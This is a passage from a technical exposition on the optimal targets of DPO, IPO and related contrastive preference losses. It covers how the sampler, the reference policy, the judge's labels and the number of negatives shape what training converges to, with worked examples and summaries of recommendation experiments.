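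The softmax loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the correct ones on every line-up. The correct probabilities now have the same form as the model's, with $r$ in place of $f$, so the best score is

$$f(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x).$$

The sampler $q$ does not appear in this result because it determines only how often each line-up occurs, not which candidate should win. The result therefore holds for every $K\ge1$ and every sampler that can produce all the responses. The candidates don't need to be independent, as long as the line-ups connect every response to every other, directly or through a chain of comparisons.

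Substituting $f=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ gives the target

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which is also the solution to the reward-maximization problem that DPO started from. In the example, the target odds are $4^{1/\beta}$ to 1. Source labels give the same odds with the even sampler, but a sampler that already favours A by 4 to 1 separates the two cases. With source labels, the target falls back to the reference policy. With comparison labels, A beats B in 25.6% of pairs and B beats A in 6.4%, so the odds are still 4 to 1 and the target stays the same.

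Responses outside the sampler's range remain a problem. Pan and colleagues prove that a gradient step on the DPO loss leaves the probability of such a response unchanged, and conclude that DPO cannot promote a good answer missing from the data. But their proof lets each response's log-ratio change independently, which is impossible because a policy's probabilities must sum to one. If a step multiplies A's probability by 1.1 and divides B's by 1.1, their total changes unless B was exactly 1.1 times as likely as A, and the probability of an unseen answer C must change to make up part of the difference. C's probability can therefore change, but nothing in the data pushes it in the right direction.

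The Plackett–Luce model also makes the strong assumption that the odds between two candidates do not depend on the other candidates present. Suppose a judge looks only at the final answers to a mathematics problem. When answers A and B both appear, the judge chooses A 80% of the time, then picks at random among the candidates that give the chosen answer. With one A and two Bs, A is eight times as likely to win as each B. With two As and one B, each A is only twice as likely to win as B. No pair of scores fits both line-ups, so minimizing the loss gives a compromise that depends on how often each line-up occurs. At $\beta=1$ with $K=2$, the target odds are about 4.6 to 1 for the even sampler and 2.9 to 1 for the one that favours A.

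### New samples and new references

When the judge does follow a reward, drawing new candidates from the current policy does not move the target as long as the reference stays fixed. One exact round reaches $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and later rounds stay there. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo et al., 2024) proves that this policy is a stationary point of DPO with fresh samples whenever the Bradley–Terry model holds. In the example with $\beta=1$, the policy stops at 2 to 1 with source labels, which is between the reference and the positives, and at 4 to 1 with comparison labels.

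If the reference is also renewed, each round multiplies the odds again. After $t$ exact rounds,

$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{t\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The example's odds at $\beta=1$ are 4 to 1, then 16 to 1, then 64 to 1. Ten such rounds have the same target as one round at $\beta=0.1$, so renewing the reference gradually removes the penalty for leaving the original model. The policy concentrates on the response with the highest reward and stops changing only when all the responses it still gives have the same reward. Unlike SPIN, this procedure can't overshoot and turn back, because a judge who prefers A still prefers A however common it becomes. Shorter rounds slow the process but don't make it stop at an earlier point.

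The rejected responses also play a different part from the first step onwards. Suppose the current policy supplies all the candidates and also serves as the reference. For one line-up, the gradient of the softmax loss is then

$$-\beta\left[\nabla\log\pi(y_{\text{win}})-\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{j=0}^{K}\nabla\log\pi(y_j)\right].$$

The sum runs over all the candidates, which come from the policy, so its expected value is zero. The expected step is therefore $\beta$ times a supervised fine-tuning step on the winners. With source labels, the factor was $\beta K/(K+1)$ and the negatives contributed nothing on average. Here the negatives are worse than the policy's typical response, so pushing them down contributes to the expected step, and with one negative it contributes exactly half.

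### Winners and losers are not independent

It is tempting to treat comparison data as source-labelled data, with the distribution of winners as $p^+$ and the distribution of losers as $q$. In the two-answer example with the even sampler, A makes up 65% of winners and 35% of losers. At $\beta=1$, the density-ratio formula then predicts odds of

$$\frac{0.65/0.35}{0.35/0.65}\approx3.45,$$

but the DPO loss converges to 4. At $\beta=0.1$ the prediction is about 238,000 to 1, less than a quarter of the true target.

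This happens because half the pairs contain two identical answers. These pairs add equally to A's shares of the winners and losers, which pulls the two shares together, but they don't affect the loss. Discarding them doesn't help. A then makes up 80% of winners and 20% of losers, so the formula predicts 16 to 1.

For any pairwise judge, write $p(y\succ q)$ for a response's *win rate* against the sampler, the chance that it beats a response drawn from $q$. Counting both positions in the pair, $y$ is the winner with probability $2q(y)\,p(y\succ q)$ and the loser with probability $2q(y)\,[1-p(y\succ q)]$. The ratio of the two is

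$$\frac{p(y\succ q)}{1-p(y\succ q)}.$$

The density-ratio formula therefore averages a response's chances of winning and then takes the log odds, whereas the reward is a log odds before any averaging. The two values are close if the judge's preferences are weak. The table shows how they differ in the example at $\beta=1$.

| How often the judge prefers A to B | Odds predicted from winners and losers | Odds DPO learns |
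|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.49 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 80% | 3.45 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 99% | 8.5 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| 100% | 9 to 1 | no finite value |

The binary loss scores each response by itself, so it does depend only on the separate distributions of winners and losers. With comparison labels, it therefore gives a different policy from the softmax loss even when $\beta=1$ and there is one negative, although the two losses agree in that case with source labels. In the example, the normalized policy that minimizes the binary loss has odds of exactly 3 to 1 with the even sampler and about 3.3 to 1 with the sampler that favours A.

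The density-ratio theorem in Pan and colleagues' *What Matters in Data for DPO?* assumes that winners and losers are independent, so its proof averages over the losers in the same way whichever response won. In the example, however, the loser is an A in 38% of the pairs that A wins and in 29% of the pairs that B wins. The theorem is correct for source labels, but it doesn't give the optimum for the comparison data described at the start of the paper.

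### Does the quality of the rejected responses matter?

Pan and colleagues use the formula to argue that the quality of the preferred responses largely determines what DPO learns. To test this, they started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had been through supervised fine-tuning. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from another preference dataset, Open Assistant 2, and collected five responses to each. A reward model ranked the five as best, high, medium, low and worst. The table gives the trained models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length. Before preference training, the model scored 12.7%.

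| Preferred response | Rejected response | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

On UltraFeedback, varying the preferred response changed the score by 10.7 points, compared with 2.9 for varying the rejected one. A better preferred response also widens the quality gap between the two, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the effect of the preferred response's quality from that of the gap. When they improved the preferred responses and held the gap roughly constant, the score rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points. When they kept the preferred responses and replaced only the rejected ones, the average reward gap grew from 1.34 to 4.51 and the score rose by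 0.8 points.

Good evidence supports the practical advice, but neither theory of the exact optimum explains why it works. If a Bradley–Terry judge had compared enough pairs, all seven rows would lead to the same policy. In these data, however, a reward model decides every comparison and each prompt contributes a single pair, so widening the gap between the two responses always lowers the loss further. The final policy then depends on how the model generalizes and when training stops. The advice probably works because the model picks up the style and content of the preferred responses, much as it would in supervised fine-tuning.

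The theory does apply to a separate experiment that used source labels. Pan and colleagues kept the best responses as positives and drew the rejected ones from the current policy. They derive that, for small $\beta$, this is approximately equivalent to supervised fine-tuning plus a weak penalty for leaving the reference, which agrees with the earlier finding of a fixed point close to $p^+$. On UltraFeedback, this version of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, and further supervised fine-tuning on the same responses scored 35.8. On Open Assistant 2, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. The two methods were always within a point of each other on four other benchmarks.

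### A judge who always picks the best

Many pipelines use a deterministic judge, such as a reward model that always selects the highest-scoring candidate. Suppose the judge in the example always prefers A. Each mixed pair then contributes $-\log\sigma(f(A)-f(B))$, and no term increases with the gap $f(A)-f(B)$, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches a minimum. The same happens with more negatives if the winner and losers come from the same set of candidates.

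*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that DPO then drives the probability of B to zero for every value of $\beta$, even though a large $\beta$ is supposed to keep the policy near the reference. Limited data can cause the same failure even when the judge is uncertain. If the judge prefers A 80% of the time, A has a 51% chance of winning all of three comparisons with B, and the data then look the same as if the judge were certain. A pair of long responses usually gets only one comparison.

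They tested this with three answers, comparing each pair once, and one answer beat both of the others. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave the winning answer all the probability at every $\beta$ they tried. They argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback has some protection because the rewards from its separately trained reward model stay finite. The softmax method in *Noise Contrastive Alignment* also avoids the problem, because it spreads the label over the candidates according to their rewards.

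Azar and colleagues' own remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. With $h=\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and their $\tau$ written as $\beta$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h(x,y^+)-h(x,y^-)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

Every comparison now asks for a finite gap, and going past it raises the loss. For two candidates drawn independently from $q$, the target is

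$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{p(y\succ q)/\beta}.$$

If the judge always prefers A, A's win rate against the even sampler is 0.75 and B's is 0.25. IPO's target odds of A over B are therefore $e^{0.5/\beta}$, which is about 1.6 to 1 at $\beta=1$ and about 148 to 1 at $\beta=0.1$.

Developers can also keep the softmax loss and the certain judge by picking the best of $n$ samples as the positive, discarding the other $n-1$, and drawing fresh, independent samples as negatives. The data then have source labels, with the best-of-$n$ distribution as $p^+$.

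To find its density, let $F(y)$ be the share of the sampler's responses that $y$ beats, and assume that ties are rare. The best of $n$ samples ranks no higher than $y$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $F(y)^n$. Differentiating with respect to $F$ gives

$$\frac{p^+(y)}{q(y)}=n\,F(y)^{n-1}.$$

This ratio never exceeds $n$, so the score no longer has to grow without limit. With $q=\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta=1$, the target is the best-of-$n$ distribution. One sample from the trained model would then have the same distribution as a judge's pick from $n$ reference samples.

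For other values of $\beta$, the target is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,F^{(n-1)/\beta}$. This is again a best-of-$m$ distribution, with

$$m=1+\frac{n-1}{\beta}.$$

With $n=4$ and $\beta=0.1$, the training target is the best of 31 samples rather than the best of four. A best-of-$m$ response beats a random response from the reference with probability $m/(m+1)$, so the target win rate is 97% instead of 80%. If developers then use the trained policy as the new sampler and reference, pick new winners from its samples, and train to the exact optimum again, the target becomes the best of $31^2=961$ samples from the original model.

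With only two possible answers, many samples tie, but the calculation is just as simple. If each of four samples is equally likely to be A or B, the best is an A unless all four are Bs, so 15/16 of the winners are A and the target odds at $\beta=1$ are 15 to 1. Using the other three samples as the losers would leave the distribution of winners unchanged, but the loss would have no finite optimum, only because the winner was picked from a set that included those losers.

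### Preferences that no reward explains

A real judge's choices may not follow a single reward. Different people may prefer different things, and pooling their votes can produce cyclic preferences. When the Bradley–Terry model fails, the sampler affects the target again.

For DPO with pairs drawn independently from $q$, Calandriello and colleagues derive the gradient for an arbitrary judge. Setting it to zero gives one equation for each response:

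$$\sum_{y'}q(y')\,p(y\succ y')=\sum_{y'}q(y')\,\sigma\big(f(y)-f(y')\big).$$

The left side is the win rate of $y$ against the sampler, and the right side is the win rate that the scores imply. DPO therefore fits each response's win rate against the sampler, even if no scores can fit every individual comparison. Because the right side rises with $f(y)$, a response with a higher win rate against the sampler has a higher score.

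Suppose three answers form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. With a uniform sampler, all three have a win rate of one half, so their scores are equal and the target is the reference policy. Now suppose the sampler produces B 80% of the time and the other two 10% each. A usually faces B, so its win rate rises to 71%, while B's stays at 50% and C's falls to 29%. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$, DPO's target gives A a probability of 64%, B 25% and C 10%.

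If the policy is the sampler, this dependence can keep it moving. A policy that favours B learns to favour A, which beats B, and then C, which beats A. In a linear approximation with a fixed, even reference, exact rounds spiral in toward equal probabilities only if $\beta$ is above about 0.69. If the reference is also renewed, they spiral outward for every $\beta$. Renewing the reference moves the policy in a constant direction under a Bradley–Terry judge, but if the judge's preferences form a cycle, the policy may circle without settling.

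The equation also casts doubt on one of Azar and colleagues' examples. They trained on four answers. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time, while the first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third and fourth 75% of the time. They report that at $\beta=0.1$ IPO ranked the fourth answer first, but DPO ranked the first answer first because of its near-certain win over the second. With evenly drawn pairs, however, the fourth answer's win rate is 69% and the first's is 50%. DPO and IPO both order their scores by win rate, so both exact optima rank the fourth answer first. The first answer would have a higher win rate than the fourth only if the sampler produced the second answer much more often, for example 70% of the time with the rest split evenly. Both losses would then rank the first answer above the fourth.

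Calandriello and colleagues study what happens to IPO when both candidates come from the current policy and the reference stays fixed. The sampler in IPO's target is then the policy itself, so a fixed point must satisfy

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{p(y\succ\pi)/\beta}.$$

They show that this policy is the *Nash equilibrium* of a game between two policies, meaning neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. Each player's payoff is its win rate against the opponent, minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference, plus $\beta$ times the opponent's. They also prove that the expected IPO step points in the same direction as a step of self-play, in which the policy improves its payoff against a frozen copy of itself. In the three-answer cycle with an even reference, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the probability, and no single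 opponent can exploit it.

DPO with fresh samples generally stops at a point other than the equilibrium. For two answers, Calandriello and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is a stationary point of DPO only if the judge is indifferent between them. In the example with $\beta=1$, the equilibrium odds are $e^{0.3}\approx1.35$ to 1, while DPO stops at 4 to 1.

Calandriello and colleagues compared the methods on summarizing news articles, with a 770-million-parameter policy. A 3-billion-parameter preference model judged the samples during training, and a larger model, PaLM 2, judged the final summaries. IPO with fresh samples beat DPO with fresh samples in 60.8% of comparisons. A variant of IPO that drew candidates from a mixture of the current policy and the reference was about equally good, losing to ordinary IPO 51.5% to 48.5%. IPO also beat a standard reinforcement-learning baseline 79.1%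 of the time, but that comparison favored IPO because they chose the best checkpoint of every other method by testing it against this fixed baseline. The comparison with DPO does not have this problem, although it covers only one task and a small model.

### Comparing the targets by win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, propose the win rate as the common measure for all these methods. They require that any measure of a model increase with the judge's preference when comparing two single responses, and that it weight responses by how often the model produces them. They prove that the only measures meeting both conditions are the win rate and the average of some increasing function of the preference probability. They then compare the target distributions of several methods.

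The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on the winners. When both candidates are drawn from the starting model $q$, its target is proportional to $q(y)\,p(y\succ q)$, where $p(y\succ q)$ is the win rate of $y$ against $q$. The win rate can't exceed one, which limits how strongly the method can favour the best response. Maximizing the win rate with a KL penalty gives IPO's target, which has the win rate in an exponent. Under a Bradley–Terry judge, DPO's target has the reward in the exponent instead, and the reward has no upper limit. The table gives the target odds of A to B with the even sampler and reference.

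| Method | 80% preference, β = 1 | 80% preference, β = 0.1 | Always prefers A, β = 1 | Always prefers A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on winners | 1.9 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| IPO, or win rate with a KL penalty | 1.3 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 148 to 1 |
| DPO | 4 to 1 | about 10⁶ to 1 | no finite value | no finite value |

For fine-tuning on winners, Zhang and Ranganath derive the exact win rate against the starting model. For a single prompt it is

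$$\tfrac12+2\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim q}\big[p(y\succ q)\big].$$

The method can improve a model only if some of its responses are better than others. In the example with an 80% preference, the win rates of A and B are 0.65 and 0.35, so their variance is 0.0225 and the new model wins 54.5% of comparisons. If a judge ranks many distinct responses without ties, the responses' win rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance is then 1/12 and the new win rate is two thirds, as expected for the best of two samples.

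DPO can reach higher win rates, but until training reaches the optimum, a lower loss does not guarantee a higher win rate. Zhang and Ranganath construct a case with three answers, to which the starting model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, in order from best to worst. A policy with probabilities of 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33 has a DPO loss of 0.59, and one with 0.56, 0.43 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.64. The second policy has a slightly higher win rate despite its higher loss, because it almost never gives the worst answer. It is also slightly closer to the starting model. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate rather than by loss.

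In experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the targets predicted the results of fine-tuning on winners well, and those of DPO at larger values of $\beta$ but not at smaller ones. Reinforcement learning did much worse than its target. On one dataset of conversations, its win rates were 70%, 64%, 69% and 55% as $\beta$ rose from 0.001 to 1 in tenfold steps, whereas the target's win rate falls steadily as $\beta$ rises. Replacing the learned reward model with the judge that had labelled the data should have helped, but win rates dropped to between 42% and 55%. Across all the reinforcement-learning runs, which used different objectives and values of $\beta$, the final training loss predicted the win rate better than any of the choices that define the target.

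## What the number of negatives changes

With unlimited data and a policy that can represent the target, training with the softmax loss reaches the same target whether it uses one negative or a thousand. The target of the uncorrected binary loss, however, shifts with $K$. In real training, both the data and the policy are limited, so the number of negatives matters even for the softmax loss. It affects how much random error the learned policy has and which approximation to the target a limited policy learns.

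### How much precision extra negatives buy

A finite dataset is a random sample of responses, so the fitted policy differs a little from the target. The usual baseline for this error is maximum likelihood, which for a policy means supervised fine-tuning on the same positives. In large samples, no standard method has lower variance than maximum likelihood.

The comparison is easiest when $p^+=q=\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta=1$. Let the policy have one parameter, write $g(y)=\nabla\log\pi(y)$, and let $V$ be the variance of $g$. At the optimum all scores are zero, so every candidate has probability $1/(K+1)$ and the gradient on one line-up is

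$$-\frac{K}{K+1}\,g(y^+)+\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{i=1}^{K}g(y_i^-).$$

The responses are independent, so the variance of this gradient is

$$\frac{K^2+K}{(K+1)^2}\,V=\frac{K}{K+1}\,V.$$

The curvature of the softmax loss is the variance of $g$ among the candidates in a line-up, which also averages $\frac{K}{K+1}V$. With $n$ line-ups, the variance of the fitted parameter is the gradient's variance divided by $n$ times the squared curvature:

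$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\frac{K}{K+1}V}{\left(\frac{K}{K+1}V\right)^2}=\Big(1+\frac1K\Big)\frac{1}{nV}.$$

For maximum likelihood, the gradient's variance and the curvature are both $V$, so the estimate has variance $1/(nV)$. The softmax loss therefore has $1+1/K$ times the variance of maximum likelihood. The factor is 2 with one negative, 1.25 with four and 1.07 with fifteen. Most of the reduction comes from the first few negatives, and using more than four can lower the variance by at most a fifth of its value at four.

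The earlier calculation for a policy that has already reached $p^+$ is an example of this. With 1,000 pairs for one prompt, the fitted odds were typically off by about 12% at $\beta=1$. Four negatives per positive would reduce that to 9%, and unlimited negatives to 8%. More negatives can't make up for a small $\beta$, since at $\beta=0.1$ the odds are off by a factor of 3 with one negative and still by a factor of 2.2 with unlimited negatives.

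Negatives also cost money. If a positive costs $c$ times as much as a negative, a fixed budget buys a number of line-ups proportional to $1/(c+K)$, so the variance is proportional to $(1+1/K)(c+K)$, which is lowest at $K=\sqrt{c}$. When positives and negatives cost the same, one negative per positive is best, and money for extra negatives is better spent on new positives. If a human-written answer costs a hundred times as much as a model sample, ten negatives per positive are best.

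The factor changes when the negatives follow a different distribution from the positives. The table gives this factor for the two-answer example, with positives distributed as (0.8, 0.2), $\beta=1$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}=q$. Variance here means the variance of the policy's log odds, relative to maximum likelihood.

| K | q = (0.8, 0.2) | q = (0.5, 0.5) | q = (0.99, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 20.8 |
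| 4 | 1.25 | 1.19 | 5.9 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 2.2 |

In the last column, B is so rare among the negatives that a positive A is almost always compared with another A, and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Extra negatives help far more here, because each one is another chance to include a B.

Ma and Collins prove a general version for models that can represent the true distribution. The mean squared error exceeds that of maximum likelihood by at most $C/\sqrt{K}$ for the softmax loss and $C/K$ for the binary loss, where $C$ depends on the problem. Both bounds hold only once $K$ passes a threshold $K_0$, so they give no guarantee for the handful of negatives common in preference training. When $p^+=q$, the softmax loss's excess error shrinks as $1/K$, faster than its bound, so the looser bound does not imply that the softmax loss is less efficient.

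Their experiments with next-word prediction on the Penn Treebank varied $K$ over a much higher range. The table gives the perplexity for three network sizes.

| K | Small, softmax | Small, binary | Medium, softmax | Medium, binary | Large, softmax | Large, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 113.8 | 106.8 | 83.2 | 82.1 | 79.3 | 76.0 |
| 400 | 112.9 | 105.6 | 82.3 | 81.5 | 77.9 | 75.6 |
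| 800 | 111.9 | 105.3 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 77.8 | 75.7 |
| 1,600 | 110.6 | 104.8 | 81.7 | 81.5 | 77.5 | 75.9 |

If the noise had matched the real distribution, going from 200 to 1,600 negatives would have lowered the variance by less than half a percent. The softmax loss improved by more than that, especially in the small network, probably because the noise words were sampled by overall word frequency, regardless of context, so most were easy to reject.

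Efficiency can't explain why both losses beat maximum likelihood, which scored 111.5, 82.7 and 78.4. When Ma and Collins added a penalty that keeps the normalizer close to constant, maximum likelihood improved to 105.4 in the small network, the same score as the softmax loss with that penalty. Some of the advantage of sampled negatives in these experiments was therefore a side effect of regularization.

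### With many negatives, the loss becomes a likelihood

Subtracting the constant $\log K$ from the softmax loss on one line-up gives

$$-f(y^+)+\log\left[\frac{e^{f(y^+)}}{K}+\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{f(y^-_i)}\right].$$

As $K$ grows, the first term in the brackets vanishes and the second approaches its average over the sampler, $\sum_y q(y)\,e^{f(y)}$. Since $e^{f}=(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\beta$, the loss approaches $-\log m(y^+)$ plus a term that does not depend on the policy, where

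$$m(y)=\frac{q(y)\,\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)^{\beta}}{\sum_{y'}q(y')\,\big(\pi(y')/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\big)^{\beta}}.$$

In the limit, training fits $m$ to the positives by maximum likelihood. Setting $m=p^+$ and solving for $\pi$ gives the same target as before.

When the negatives come from the reference policy and $\beta=1$, $m$ is the policy itself and the limit is supervised fine-tuning. The denominator is then $\sum_y\pi(y)$, which is always 1, so the negatives only estimate a number we already know. At $\beta=0.1$, $m$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{0.9}\,\pi^{0.1}$, a blend dominated by the reference. Training makes this blend match the distribution of the positives, so the policy has to move much further from the reference than that distribution is. The denominator is no longer known, so the negatives are needed to estimate it.

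Gutmann and colleagues derive the corresponding limit for the corrected binary loss. They also cite a proof that, in large samples with a fixed noise distribution, noise-contrastive estimation has lower variance than maximum likelihood estimation that estimates the normalizer by averaging over noise samples.

A policy that can represent the target reaches it for every $K$. A policy that can't has to accept some errors to reduce others, and $K$ affects how heavily the loss weighs each error. Suppose the earlier example also has a third answer, C, which is never a positive and has a probability of 0.001 under the reference. At $\beta=1$, with negatives from the reference, the target probabilities of A, B and C are (0.8, 0.2, 0). Suppose also that a limited policy can reach only two distributions. The first is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which gives A and B equal probability. The second is (0.4, 0.1, 0.5),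 which has the right odds of A to B but gives C half the time.

| | Policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Policy (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax loss with one negative | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Supervised fine-tuning loss | 0.69 | 1.19 |

With one negative, the softmax loss is lower for the policy that answers C half the time. As with the binary loss earlier, answering C adds little to the loss because C is so rarely a negative. With more negatives, C is among them more often, and somewhere between 50 and 100 the loss becomes lower for the other policy. That is well above the usual number in preference training, and a rarer answer would require even more negatives.

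There is a cheaper way to approach the likelihood, which is to increase the weight of the negatives without sampling more of them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood*, multiply the noise term of the binary loss by a number $M$ and adjust the sigmoid by $\log M$ to match. In the gradient, each response then has the weight

$$\frac{M}{M+\pi(y)/q(y)},$$

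which approaches 1, its value in supervised fine-tuning. This is also the weight in SPACE's gradient, with $M$ in place of $K$.

For long answers, adding a few more negatives hardly delays how soon this weight shrinks. With one negative, the weight starts at 1/2. With seven, it starts higher but falls to 1/2 once the log-probability of each word in a 200-word answer has risen by about 0.01.

However, a larger weight $M$ can't fully replace more samples. Yu and colleagues bound the squared difference between their gradient and that of maximum likelihood by two terms. One falls as $1/M^2$. The other comes from sampling and can grow as $M^2/n$ for $n$ samples unless the density ratio is smooth. By their theory, the best $M$ should therefore grow no faster than $\sqrt{n}$. In their experiments, performance was worse on either side of an intermediate $M$.

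### The ceiling of log(K + 1)

Another common argument for more negatives comes from InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018. Its lower bound on the average of $\mathrm{KL}(p^+\,\|\,q)$, which is the mutual information when $q$ is $p(y)$, equals $\log(K+1)$ minus the softmax loss. The loss is never negative, so

$$\log(K+1)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{softmax}}\;\le\;\log(K+1).$$

The loss gives a lower bound on the divergence, and this bound can't exceed 0.69 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) with one negative or 2.77 with fifteen. *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which cites a 2019 analysis by Poole and colleagues for this limit, says that if the true value is above the limit, a sufficiently powerful model should reach the limit within a few epochs. After that, the loss can't be used to tell a divergence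 of 5 nats from one of 50.

The ceiling applies to the value of the loss, not to the scores that minimize it. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) shows that the bound is loose when the mutual information exceeds the ceiling, but the best score is still the PMI plus a constant for each prompt. Suppose 99.9% of the positives are A, the rest are B, and the sampler draws A and B equally often. With a single negative, the gap between their scores converges to $\log 999\approx6.9$, about ten times the ceiling of $\log 2$.

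The difficulty can return when data is limited. In this example, B beats A in only one pair out of 2,000. A dataset of 1,000 pairs will probably contain no such pair, and without one the loss has no finite optimum.

### When positives and negatives are far apart

The divergence between the two distributions can be very large for long responses. If each word of a 200-word answer is on average 0.25 nats more likely under $p^+$ than under $q$, the divergence is 50 nats. A line-up would need about $5\times10^{21}$ candidates for its ceiling to reach that value.

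The positive is then easy to pick out in nearly every line-up. If its score leads that of each of the $K$ negatives by $d$, the softmax loss pushes the positive's score up with weight $K/(K+e^{d})$. At a lead of 10, this weight is about 0.00005 with one negative and 0.0007 with fifteen. Training has almost stopped, although the correct lead, given by the log density ratios, is over 50. Using fifteen negatives instead of one lets the lead grow by only $\log 15\approx2.7$ more before the weight falls to the same value.

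Researchers call this the density-chasm problem. Yu and colleagues say it begins at a divergence of tens of nats, where a classifier can be almost perfect and still estimate the ratio poorly. Gutmann and colleagues illustrate it with ten-dimensional bell curves. As they widen the noise distribution, the loss flattens around its minimum, so very different estimates fit the data about equally well.

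One remedy is to cross the gap in steps. Rhodes and colleagues, whose work Gutmann and colleagues describe, place intermediate distributions between the two and estimate the ratio between each pair of neighbours. The logs of these ratios add up to the log of the whole ratio. Training on the policy's own negatives has a similar effect when developers renew the sampler and the reference together:

$$\log\frac{p^+}{\pi_0}=\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}+\log\frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1}+\dots+\log\frac{p^+}{\pi_T}.$$

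Here the intermediate distributions are the policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$ from successive rounds, so nobody has to design them. Each round starts with all scores at zero and a strong gradient, and if the policy is improving, the remaining distance shrinks each round. Improving the sampler can therefore help where increasing $K$ can't. This would also explain why extra negatives helped SPACE in its first round but no longer did by its third.

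### Recommendation experiments

Most experiments that vary the number of negatives come from recommendation, where the response is the title of a film, book or artist. The negatives are items from a catalogue rather than samples from the policy. Drawing them takes almost no compute and their distribution stays fixed, which suits a study of $K$, but the results may not carry over to negatives sampled from the policy.

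S-DPO, a softmax method for recommendation by Chen and colleagues, is the earliest of these. They tried 1, 3, 5, 8, 10 and 15 random items as negatives on LastFM, a dataset of music listening, and accuracy rose with each increase. They stopped at 15 because of limited time and computing power. On three datasets, they also compared the softmax loss with DPO applied to the same three negatives as separate pairs. The scores are the share of cases in which the model's first choice was the item the user chose.

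| | LastFM | MovieLens | Goodreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One negative | 0.634 | 0.495 | 0.638 |
| Three negatives, separate pairs | 0.641 | 0.495 | 0.663 |
| Three negatives, softmax loss | 0.648 | 0.526 | 0.666 |

Having more negatives accounted for nearly all of the gain on Goodreads, whichever loss used them, and about half of the gain on LastFM. The MovieLens scores are all multiples of 1/95, as they would be with 95 test cases, so the softmax loss's advantage there amounts to three correct answers.

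Chen and colleagues also observe that S-DPO's validation loss falls faster and further than DPO's. This comparison is not informative by itself, because the loss with $K$ negatives starts at $\log(K+1)$. S-DPO with three negatives starts at 1.39, while DPO, which uses one, starts at 0.69, so S-DPO's loss has further to fall.

The sampler in these experiments was roughly uniform, so at $\beta=1$ the target is approximately proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,p^+$ rather than $p^+$. The reference had already had supervised fine-tuning on users' choices. If it matched $p^+$, the product would be $(p^+)^2$, and an item twice as popular as another among similar users would become four times as likely. This sharpening doesn't depend on $K$, and it suits a test that counts only the first choice. Extra negatives probably helped the model get closer to this target in three epochs of training.

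Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, found that adding negatives stopped improving accuracy at some point. Their method, NAPO, adds negatives borrowed from similar users in the same training batch. With three sampled negatives per user, each comparison includes 33 negatives, but accuracy was no better than with fewer. Sharing negatives in this way raised S-DPO's accuracy from 0.666 to 0.741 on Goodreads and from 0.645 to 0.686 on LastFM, a larger improvement than Chen and colleagues obtained by going from one negative to three.

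However, these are not 33 negatives in the sense of $K$, because Ding and colleagues save computation by reusing the log-probability that the model gave each borrowed item under the other user's prompt. The loss therefore compares $\log\pi(y^+\mid x)$ with $\log\pi(y^-\mid x')$, and the borrowed item's probability under $x$ is never computed. The derivation of the softmax target doesn't apply, since it assumes that the positive and all its negatives share one prompt. Sharing also leaves the number of distinct prompt–negative combinations at three per user and only uses each one in more comparisons.

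In *Mult-DPO* (June 2026), Zhu, Steck and colleagues extend the softmax loss to several positives at once. They test models on the full catalogue with NDCG@5, which rewards placing the right items near the top of a list of five. The scores below are for a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

| | Goodreads | MovieLens-10M | Reddit-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (BigRec) | 0.078 | 0.066 | 0.104 |
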